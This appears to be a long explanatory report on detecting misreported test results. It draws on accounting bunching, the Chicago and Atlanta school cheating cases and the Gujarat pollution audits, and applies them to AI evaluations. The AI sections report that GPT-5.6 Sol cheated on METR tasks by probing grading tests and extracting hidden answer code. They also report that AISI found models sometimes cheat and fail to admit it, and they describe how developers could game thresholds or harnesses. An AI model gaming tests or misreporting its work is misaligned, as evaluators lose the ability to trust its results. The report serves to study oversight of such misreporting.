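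Unscaled earnings also have a problem. A company whose shares cost a few cents will usually report earnings within a few cents of zero however badly it does. Many such companies lose money, so they can fill in a real gap just below zero. Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk returned to the dispute in *Do Scaling and Selection Explain Earnings Discontinuities?* (2015) and concluded that scaling and selection do not explain the discontinuities.

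In *Earnings Management and Accounting Income Aggregation* (2007), John Jacob and Bjorn Jorgensen compared companies' official fiscal years with unofficial ones, made by adding up four quarters of profit ending at a different date. The companies and their businesses are the same, but managers have much less reason to care whether the unofficial years show a profit. The gap at zero appeared in the official years and was much weaker or absent in the unofficial ones. If scaling or sample selection alone had caused the gap, it should have appeared in both.

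Part of the gap may still have causes other than misreporting. William Beaver, Maureen McNichols and Karen Nelson argued in 2007 that tax shrinks profits towards zero but shrinks losses less, and that large one-off charges push loss-making companies further below zero. Together, these effects leave more companies just above zero and fewer just below.

Thomas Gilliam, Frank Heflin and Jeffrey Paterson reported in *Evidence That the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity Has Disappeared* (2015) that the gap had been absent since 2002, the year the Sarbanes–Oxley Act tightened American rules on company accounts. Companies still paid tax after 2002 and researchers still divided by market value, so neither can easily explain why the gap disappeared. The timing fits the view that managers had caused much of the gap and then became more careful. It doesn't show that accounts became honest, because managers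 may have turned to other targets, such as stock-market analysts' profit forecasts.

### What a spike can and cannot prove

Retakes, conversion charts, re-marking and scaling can all produce a spike innocently. The best evidence of misreporting therefore comes from a comparison in which the innocent cause is still present but the incentive or opportunity to misreport is not. In the disputes over exams and accounts, central marking, the withheld pass mark and the unofficial financial years each provide such a comparison.

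The shape of the spike also helps distinguish misreporting from real improvement. Schools that concentrate on borderline pupils, like those Neal and Schanzenbach studied in Chicago, will move some of them from just below the line to above it. But a teacher cannot teach a pupil to score exactly 65, so the pupils' marks will vary and form a gentle bulge instead of a jump.

A jump at the cutoff is stronger evidence of manipulation than a smooth distribution is of honesty. A careful cheat could raise some papers to 66 and others to 70, leaving a much smaller jump at 65. Even careless cheating is hard to detect in a small class, because an honest class may have no scores just below the cutoff by chance. If honest classes of 30 average three papers between 60 and 64, about 5 percent of them will have none there, so an inspector who checked 300 honest classes would find about 15 that looked suspicious.

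Even overwhelming evidence of lifting across a whole population does not show which papers were lifted. In the invented exam, about 1,000 of the 1,530 papers with a mark of 65 were lifted, so someone who called one of them a false pass at random would be right about 65 percent of the time. Cancelling all 1,530 passes would also fail about 530 pupils who had earned theirs.

Investigators can still use the pattern to decide where to look. In 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced its first cases from a programme that screens companies' reported earnings per share for signs of manipulation. Investigators started from the screening, but the cases rested on particular entries in the companies' books.

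### Why AI danger tests leave no usable pattern

McCrary's formula gives a rough estimate of how much data a bunching test of AI developers would need. Suppose developers misreported so often that results just on the safe side of a threshold were twice as common as those just on the dangerous side. A researcher would need about 350 results close to the threshold to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. A developer that releases a few major models a year would not produce that many even over decades.

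The available results would not belong in one distribution, because developers replace tests when they become too easy for newer models and also revise thresholds, as Anthropic did several times in 2026. Some decisions do not rest on a score at all. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research.

Even if many developers combined their results, those close to a threshold would accumulate slowly. If twelve developers each tested four models a year for five kinds of danger, they would produce 240 results a year. If one in ten fell close to a threshold, a researcher would have 24 useful results a year and would need almost 15 years to collect 350. It would take longer still because the chance errors in five tests of the same model are partly correlated.

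Pooling would also require a common scale. Measuring each result's distance from its threshold in standard errors would make the results roughly comparable. For example, a model that solves 40 of 100 dangerous tasks when the threshold is 50 is about two standard errors below it, while a model that solves 4 of 10 when the threshold is 5 is less than one standard error below it, even though both solved 40 percent.

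Economists have looked for this pattern in their own field. For *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back* (2016), Abel Brodeur and colleagues collected about 50,000 statistical tests from leading economics journals. The tests addressed many different questions but shared a conventional threshold for significance, so the researchers could put them all on one scale. They found too few results just short of the threshold and too many just past it, and estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the results just past it should have fallen short.

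AI developers share no such threshold, and they don't have to publish every result. A pooled study would need each developer to register its tests and thresholds in advance and then report all the scores to an outside body, including scores for models it decided not to release. If developers reported only the models they released, few scores would fall on the dangerous side of the threshold even if every score were accurate, because the models that failed would be left out.

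Even with a complete collection of scores, looking for bunching would miss the false pass that is easiest to produce. A developer that tests a model without proper tools can push its score far below the threshold, among the scores of models that really are harmless. Bunching is more likely if a developer keeps re-running a test or dropping tasks and stops at the first score that passes.

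## Examining the records and testing again

Bunching shows up only across many results, so judging a single class or model requires more than the final score. Pupils' answers and erasures and the logs of a model's runs often still exist after an organisation has published the score, and sometimes an outsider can repeat the test.

### Two signs of cheating in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that teachers or administrators had changed answer sheets or given pupils the answers. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades gave on a multiple-choice test of reading and maths between 1993 and 2000.

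One was a jump in scores that vanished the next year. A class that has really learned more should keep some of its gain, but a gain that came from altered answer sheets disappears unless next year's teacher cheats too. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 (the smallest in the city for that subject, grade and year) to 1 (the largest), and did the same for the gain those pupils made a year later. They then calculated

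SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might also rank 0.95 this year, then make an ordinary gain and rank 0.50 the next, which gives it 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

The other sign was a strange pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt predicted how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, based on the pupil's past and future scores and background, and used four measures to find classes that departed from the predictions:

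- The least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions. If 15 weak pupils all get the last five questions right, that is suspicious, because the hardest questions usually come last.
- How closely the pupils' answers matched over the whole test.
- Whether the matches were concentrated on a few questions, as they would be if a teacher had changed only those.
- Whether pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with other pupils who had the same total score.

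They ranked the classes on each measure and added up the squares of the four ranks.

Either sign can have an innocent cause. A gain may vanish because a good teacher was followed by a bad one, and pupils may make the same mistakes because they had the same lessons. But honest classes should rarely show both signs strongly. In most of the data, classes with somewhat stranger answers were only slightly more likely to have a vanishing gain, while vanishing gains were far more common among the classes with the strangest answers.

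Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship between the two signs in ordinary classes to predict how many of the most suspicious classes would have vanishing gains without cheating, and they counted any excess as cheating. For example, if the ordinary pattern predicts vanishing gains in 60 of the most suspicious classes and 260 have them, the estimate is 200 cheating classes. This assumes that the two signs would have been just as weakly related in the most suspicious classes if nobody had cheated, which cannot be checked directly.

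They estimated that somebody had cheated on at least one of the four parts of the test in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classes each year, depending on how extreme a class's results had to be to count as cheating. The true share was probably higher. The researchers tested their method by altering real answer strings on a computer. When they imitated crude cheating by changing six answers for half the class, the method caught fewer than 60 percent of the cases. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught 4 percent. It wrongly flagged only 2 percent of simulated classes in which a good teacher had produced the same gain as the six changed answers.

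Cheating increased when more depended on the test. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. In classes one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the estimated rate of cheating on a given part of the test by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points, from a base of 1.1 percent. Classes with average or better results showed no increase. Teachers most often cheated for pupils who had scored somewhat below the national median the year before. A few extra right answers for these pupils could help a school avoid probation.

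Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers to cheat.

On New York's Regents exams, by contrast, pressure on schools made little difference. One possible reason is that a teacher could raise a borderline essay by a point and think of it as a judgment call. Teachers can't think that about filling in the right answers for half a class, so they may need a stronger reason to do it.

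### Checking the method with a retest

In 2002, Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, read this research and invited the two economists to help choose classes for a retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results. The district retested 117 classes, 76 under suspicion and the rest for comparison. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely.

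The table gives the reading results in the test's own units. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Classes | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Strange answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

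The staff told pupils in every group that the retest would not affect them. This may have made pupils try less hard, but the comparison groups lost little or nothing. The classes with large gains and normal answers are the most useful comparison, because they show that a large gain doesn't usually disappear on a second test. There were only 17 of these classes, and none had a large fall in reading. But even if 16 percent of such classes would have one, a sample of 17 would contain none about one time in 20.

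The maths results were less clear. The most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points but had still gained 19.3 since the previous year, more than the city's average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt think this is because they had to choose classes before the next year's scores existed. Without those scores, they relied more on large gains, so they probably picked some honest classes that had learned a lot.

The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms and later began disciplinary action against some staff. The researchers knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the district had punished anyone for cheating on this test.

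### From erasures to convictions in Atlanta

Jacob and Levitt never saw the answer sheets themselves. Investigators in Georgia did, and could look for pencil marks that someone had rubbed out.

In 2009, pupils across Georgia took a multiple-choice test that helped determine whether their schools met federal targets. The company that scored it used scanners to count the answers changed from wrong to right on each pupil's sheet. It flagged every class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the state average. The state published the analysis in February 2010, and the governor appointed a team to investigate Atlanta's schools that August.

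The Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011) puts the odds of a three-standard-deviation result at one in 370. That figure counts deviations in both directions, so if honest classes follow a bell curve, about 13 in every 10,000 will be flagged by chance. A class may also make many honest corrections because its teacher has pupils check their work.

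Neither explanation comes close to accounting for Atlanta's results. More than a fifth of classes were over the limit in 52 of its 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of the state. At Parks Middle School, the scoring company flagged 89.5 percent of classes, and those classes averaged 11.9 standard deviations above the state norm.

The investigators nevertheless acknowledged that erasures alone do not prove cheating. They had the company rescan answer sheets, counted erasures by hand, and used the data to decide whom to question. After more than 2,100 interviews, they concluded that cheating had occurred in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed.

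One teacher at Parks admitted opening the sealed test booklets with a razor blade, copying them and melting the plastic wrapping shut with a lighter. Colleagues met during the week of the test to change answers. In 2010, after press coverage and visits by state monitors to some of the district's schools, the share of flagged classes at Parks fell to 4 percent.

The figure of 178 combines people who changed answers with people who failed to stop them. Thirty-eight were principals, who either took part or should have known, according to the Georgia governor's office in *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011). In eight of the 44 schools, investigators held only the principal responsible, and nobody at those schools confessed.

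The district could have acted earlier. GOSA, a state agency, audited a 2008 summer retest and found that pupils at Deerwood Academy averaged 3.44 changes from wrong to right, compared with 0.75 across the state. It summarised the district's reply as "No Evidence, No Basis, and No Confession" (GOSA, 2009). But the district had conducted the investigation itself, and it had an interest in finding nothing. A Deerwood employee confessed when outsiders examined the 2009 test.

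Prosecutors indicted 35 people in 2013, according to Reuters' *Eleven former Atlanta public school educators guilty in test-cheating case*. Cook (2015) reported in *Atlanta schools trial closes the book on cheating* that 21 pleaded guilty before the trial. Twelve others went on trial, and in April 2015 a jury convicted 11 of them of racketeering and acquitted one. Two of those convicted lost their appeals and went to prison in 2018, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*. WSB-TV reported that a judge later let the last five avoid prison if they apologised to pupils.

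That makes 32 convictions out of 178 people named. The other 146 were not necessarily innocent, because a criminal conviction needs more proof than an official finding. The governor had also said that teachers who told the investigators the truth should not face prosecution.

### Comparing the result with a test that doesn't count

A teacher who raises scores by drilling pupils on the kinds of question that appear every year leaves no suspicious erasures for an inspector to find. Researchers can detect this by comparing the scores with those from a second test of the same skills that has no consequences for the school. If scores rise only on the test that counts, part of the gain is inflation, meaning a rise in scores without an equal rise in what pupils know.

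Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron made this comparison in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1998). Kentucky rewarded schools for improving on its own test and could penalise those that declined. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-graders' maths scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations on that test, but by only 0.17 on NAEP, the national test used to compare state standards. If the two tests measure the same thing, about 72 percent of the gain on Kentucky's test was inflation.

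Kentucky's test and NAEP may not measure quite the same thing. Suppose Kentucky's test included a lot of statistics and NAEP included little. If teachers got much better at teaching statistics, pupils would really know more maths, but NAEP scores would largely fail to reflect it. Low effort on NAEP is a weaker objection, because pupils had no reason to try in 1992 either, and the same low effort in both years would leave the gain unchanged.

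Koretz and Barron also compared reused questions with new ones within Kentucky's test. Schools with bigger gains tended to do especially well on the reused maths questions relative to the new ones. Coaching on old questions can explain this pattern, which a difference in subject matter between Kentucky's test and NAEP cannot easily explain.

A comparison like this cannot show whether teachers changed answers or only taught to the test. The Chicago retest was better suited to detecting altered answer sheets, because it was another version of the same test, given only weeks later. Pupils drilled on the usual types of question would have done well both times.

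### What a model's transcripts reveal

In AI testing, the transcript is the closest thing to an answer sheet. It records everything the model wrote and did during a task, so it can show that the model reached the right answer by a forbidden method, which the score alone would not reveal.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

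GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software, at least as far as METR could detect. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to uncover the tests that would be used to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

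| Runs with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR can measure reliably |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if the tester drops those runs, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The first two rules put the curve below 50 percent at this task length, but the third keeps it above, which moves the estimated horizon to much longer tasks.

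None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Dropping those runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because METR published all three estimates, readers could see how inconclusive the test was.

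The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitors its own tests for actions that fall outside a task's scope or break its rules. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reported in 2026 that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat. It found no consistent relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried. AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts of its hacking tests, and it treats the results as a minimum because that model can miss cases.

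Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable substitute for reading the transcripts. They did not consistently admit it, and less than half the time they said that what they had done was wrong. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the forbidden action, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

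AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. But reviewers can only rule out the kinds of cheating they recognise, and AISI expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to spot.

### Discarded runs and scoring code

Transcripts can mislead if the developer hands over only some of them. A log of every run started, including those that crashed or that the team discarded, lets an outsider check the selection. Suppose a developer ran a danger test 12 times and discarded four runs because of "technical errors". If the errors had nothing to do with the results, the discarded runs should look much like the others until they broke off. The explanation is hard to believe if the model was doing dangerously well in all four.

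Changing the scoring code can change a result even when the transcripts stay the same. Suppose a danger test has 200 tasks, and a model passes if it scores below one third. The model completes 60 tasks, fails 110 and runs out of time on 30. If the code counts the timeouts as failures, the score is 60/200, or 30 percent, and the model passes. If the code leaves them out, the score is 60/170, or 35 percent, and the model fails. Either choice could be reasonable. The history of changes to the code would show whether the developer chose before or after it saw the result.

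### Fresh questions and independent tests

Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's records. They can pay for access like any other customer and run the benchmark themselves, which is how outsiders discovered the difference between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished maths problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better set-up or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower score close to Epoch's. The retest didn't show that the 25 percent was false, but a customer who expected that performance from the released model wouldn't have got it.

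A tester needs new questions to find out whether a model saw the old ones in training, because repeating the old ones will not reveal this. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maths competitions as soon as the organisers released the problems. It found strong signs that models had already seen the problems from AIME 2024, an American competition that developers often use as a benchmark. The best models also did well on hard new competitions, so contamination had inflated some scores but was not the only reason they were high.

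A lower score on new questions can also mean that the new questions are harder. Testing people on them helps to rule this out. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, report leading scores only on puzzles they keep from the public. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the hidden puzzles in the first edition scored 97 and 98 percent, and at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second. Impossible questions would therefore not explain why a model did well on the published puzzles and badly on the hidden ones.

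Readers cannot check secret test questions for mistakes, so they have to trust the organisation that holds them. Testing a commercial model also sends the questions to its developer's computers, so a hidden set can gradually leak.

### Two accurate scores for GPT-6 Astra

A model can get different scores on the same test even when the questions are hidden and the tester is independent. In September 2026, the organisers of ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the third edition, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. Both scores are accurate and come from the same games. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves.

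With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the earlier part of a long game into a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, three of which appear here:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
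|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness with effort set to maximum.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the company's researchers looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low. The official software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When they changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI argued that the new settings match how its customers use the model.

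ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because the harness treats every company's model alike. It now publishes both scores with labels. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, and the other is better for estimating what Astra can do when customers use it.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though only the latter came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8 percent.

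The same gap would matter more in a test for dangerous capabilities. If the threshold were 80 percent, a developer could accurately report a score of 62.7 percent for a model that scores 99.9 percent with two ordinary settings changed.

### Records to request

Who keeps the records affects how far they can be trusted. The Atlanta investigators found that district officials had altered and destroyed documents, but the scoring company could still rescan the answer sheets. An AI developer usually holds all its own logs, so a copy made by an outsider during the test is more reliable than one the developer supplies months later. Refusing to share records does not prove misreporting, because transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities can contain hazardous instructions, and later models may have already seen any published questions. In those cases, an evaluator can inspect the records privately.

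| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Each pupil's answers, or the model's result on each task | Blocks of identical answers, hard questions right and easy ones wrong, or a total that doesn't add up |
| Original answer sheets, or full transcripts | Erasures, cheating by the model, broken tools, or a model that gave up early |
| A log of every run started, with reasons for discarding any | Repeated attempts, or failures removed as "errors" |
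| The scoring code and its history of changes | Dropped tasks, or rules that changed after the first result |
| The harness, prompts, tools, time limits and reasoning effort | A set-up that makes the model look weaker or stronger than it would be in use |
| The exact version of the model tested | A score that belongs to a different model from the one on sale |
| The rule for counting runs with cheating, and the score under other rules | A result that depends on one debatable choice |
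| A list of who could reach the answer sheets or logs, and when | An opportunity to change them after the test |
| Results on a later test, a low-stakes test or fresh questions | Gains that vanish, or that never extended beyond the original questions |

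## Choosing and paying the outside auditor

An outside auditor who reads the records or repeats the test can catch misreporting that a reader of the final score would miss. But if the organisation being audited chooses and pays the auditor, a lenient auditor will find work more easily than a strict one. Some American companies seem to have changed auditors to get a more lenient one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator tested whether auditors reported more truthfully when the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them.

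### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that, since 1996, had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the chimney, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

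An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. An auditor who took all the measurements at the average price would have lost money, so many probably skipped some.

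The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a reformed one, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
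3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places and arrived unannounced. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings compared best with the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

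If each audit independently has a 20 percent chance of a back-check, an auditor who does ten audits has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one back-check. The colleges also had no clients to protect among these plants, because the rules let them audit only a more polluting class of factory.

### What the back-checks found

At the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. One pollutant was particulate matter from chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit, while the colleges found that 41 percent were.

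The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the back-check readings were widely spread, with only 19 percent in that range. Honest readings could also bunch if plants spent just enough on filters to comply, or if the state set the limit at a level that plants could just about meet, but in either case the back-checks would have bunched too.

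The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently some auditors wrote down a figure just inside the limit without measuring anything, even for plants that would have passed an honest test.

The table covers all the air and water pollutants and gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
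| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The 29-point gap is the researchers' estimate of how often auditors falsely reported compliance under the old system. The reform cut false reporting by about 80 percent.

Plants knew when an auditor was coming, so some of the gap might have come from plants running their filters that day. The auditor's low reading would then have been accurate, and the surprise back-check would have been higher. But plants in the reformed system also knew their audit dates, and there the gap nearly disappeared. A more serious limitation is that the back-checked plants under the old system were not a random sample. The researchers favoured plants whose auditors also worked in the reformed system, so the gap for all plants under the old system may not be exactly 29 points.

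That choice also helped show whether the reform had changed auditors' behaviour or merely attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that those from reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and reported it more truthfully when the terms of their work changed.

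The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the reformed audit system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if audits were accurate. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time, but it rarely did so for small violations.

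The average fall is less certain than the change in reporting, since it depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

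### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the reformed system got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work without the rest. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. One who faced back-checks but still needed to win clients would gain from a reputation for leniency.

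The bonus for accurate auditing began a year after the other reforms, so there is some separate evidence that it helped. Pollution readings at reformed plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system when the bonus began. Actual pollution is unlikely to have risen that suddenly, so auditors were probably reporting more of it. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and other things changed that January. For example, the number of audit firms working in the reformed system rose from 18 in the first year to 27 in the second, and the new firms may account for some of the jump.

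The evidence for back-checks alone is weaker. Under the old system, auditors with a recently back-checked client reported more accurately on their other clients, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again. The researchers describe this finding as tentative.

The study does not separately estimate the effects of random assignment and central payment, the two parts that reformers of other audit markets ask for most often. It does show that limiting how long an auditor can keep a client was not enough, since Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings while such a limit was in place.

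### Financial auditing after Enron

Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts. Shortly before the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million in one year for the audit and about $27 million for other work. An Andersen partner who upset Enron over its accounts would have risked losing both fees.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients and gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of directors instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of making companies change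 auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The PCAOB's inspections resemble Gujarat's back-checks, but American companies still pay for their own audits.

Duflo and colleagues thought reputation might do more good in financial auditing than in Gujarat, because a few large firms dominate the market and have a lot to lose. But they added that recent American history showed reputation was not enough. They also cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

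### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

The PCAOB inspects only a sample of each large firm's audits. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, these inspections give firms a reason to do every audit properly only if the firms can't predict which ones it will inspect.

KPMG had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections of its audits. In 2015, it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about planned inspections, and over the next two years people still working at the PCAOB leaked lists of audits due to be inspected. Senior staff at KPMG used the lists to review and revise the paperwork for some of those audits after the firm had issued its opinions, so the inspectors would have seen better work than KPMG had done for investors. The scheme ended in 2017 after someone inside KPMG raised the alarm and the firm reported it to the regulators.

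In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over the leaked lists and over cheating on its internal training exams. Auditors had shared answers with colleagues, including on training that the SEC had ordered after earlier audit failures. Some also lowered the pass mark by changing a number in an exam's web link, and a few passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct. A developer that moves a threshold after seeing a result is likewise changing the pass mark on its own test.

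Other large firms had similar problems:

| Firm | Regulator and year | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, United States | SEC, 2019 | $50 million | Leaked inspection lists and cheating on training exams |
| EY, United States | SEC, 2022 | $100 million | Cheating on exams for accountants' licences and training, and withholding evidence |
| KPMG, Netherlands | PCAOB, 2024 | $25 million | Widespread sharing of exam answers, and inaccurate statements to investigators |

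Some EY staff cheated on an ethics exam. When the SEC asked about cheating, EY implied that it had no current problem, although it had just received a report of one.

None of this proves that the firms gave clients false opinions. The people who cheated may have thought the exams were a waste of time, and a busy auditor can share answers and still be honest about a client's accounts. But a professional duty to report honestly did not stop auditors from misreporting when they had to pass a test themselves, so their supervisors can't rely on what auditors report about themselves.

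### Who pays AI evaluators

Organisations that test AI models vary much more than accounting firms do, and most are small. METR, the non-profit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). In August 2026, it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Accenture, a large consulting company, also tests models through its AI business, Faculty.

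Until September 2026, developers mostly brought in these groups for particular models or incidents. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company to observe its work continuously, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, President Trump presented technology executives at the White House with a one-page voluntary accord, in which he encouraged each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

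Anthropic then announced that Faculty's staff would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly and said the urgency of the work justified this. It acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. CNBC also reported that Anthropic was discussing trials of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds. On 9 October, OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors".

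The arrangement with Faculty resembles the old system in Gujarat because the client chose the auditor and pays it. There is no evidence that Faculty has softened any finding. One client's fees also matter less to a company as large as Accenture than to a start-up, though Accenture may have other business with AI companies to protect.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR took no money from OpenAI for investigating how the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Evaluators have much less to study without access to unreleased models and internal records, and a developer can withdraw that access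 as easily as a factory in Gujarat could change auditors.

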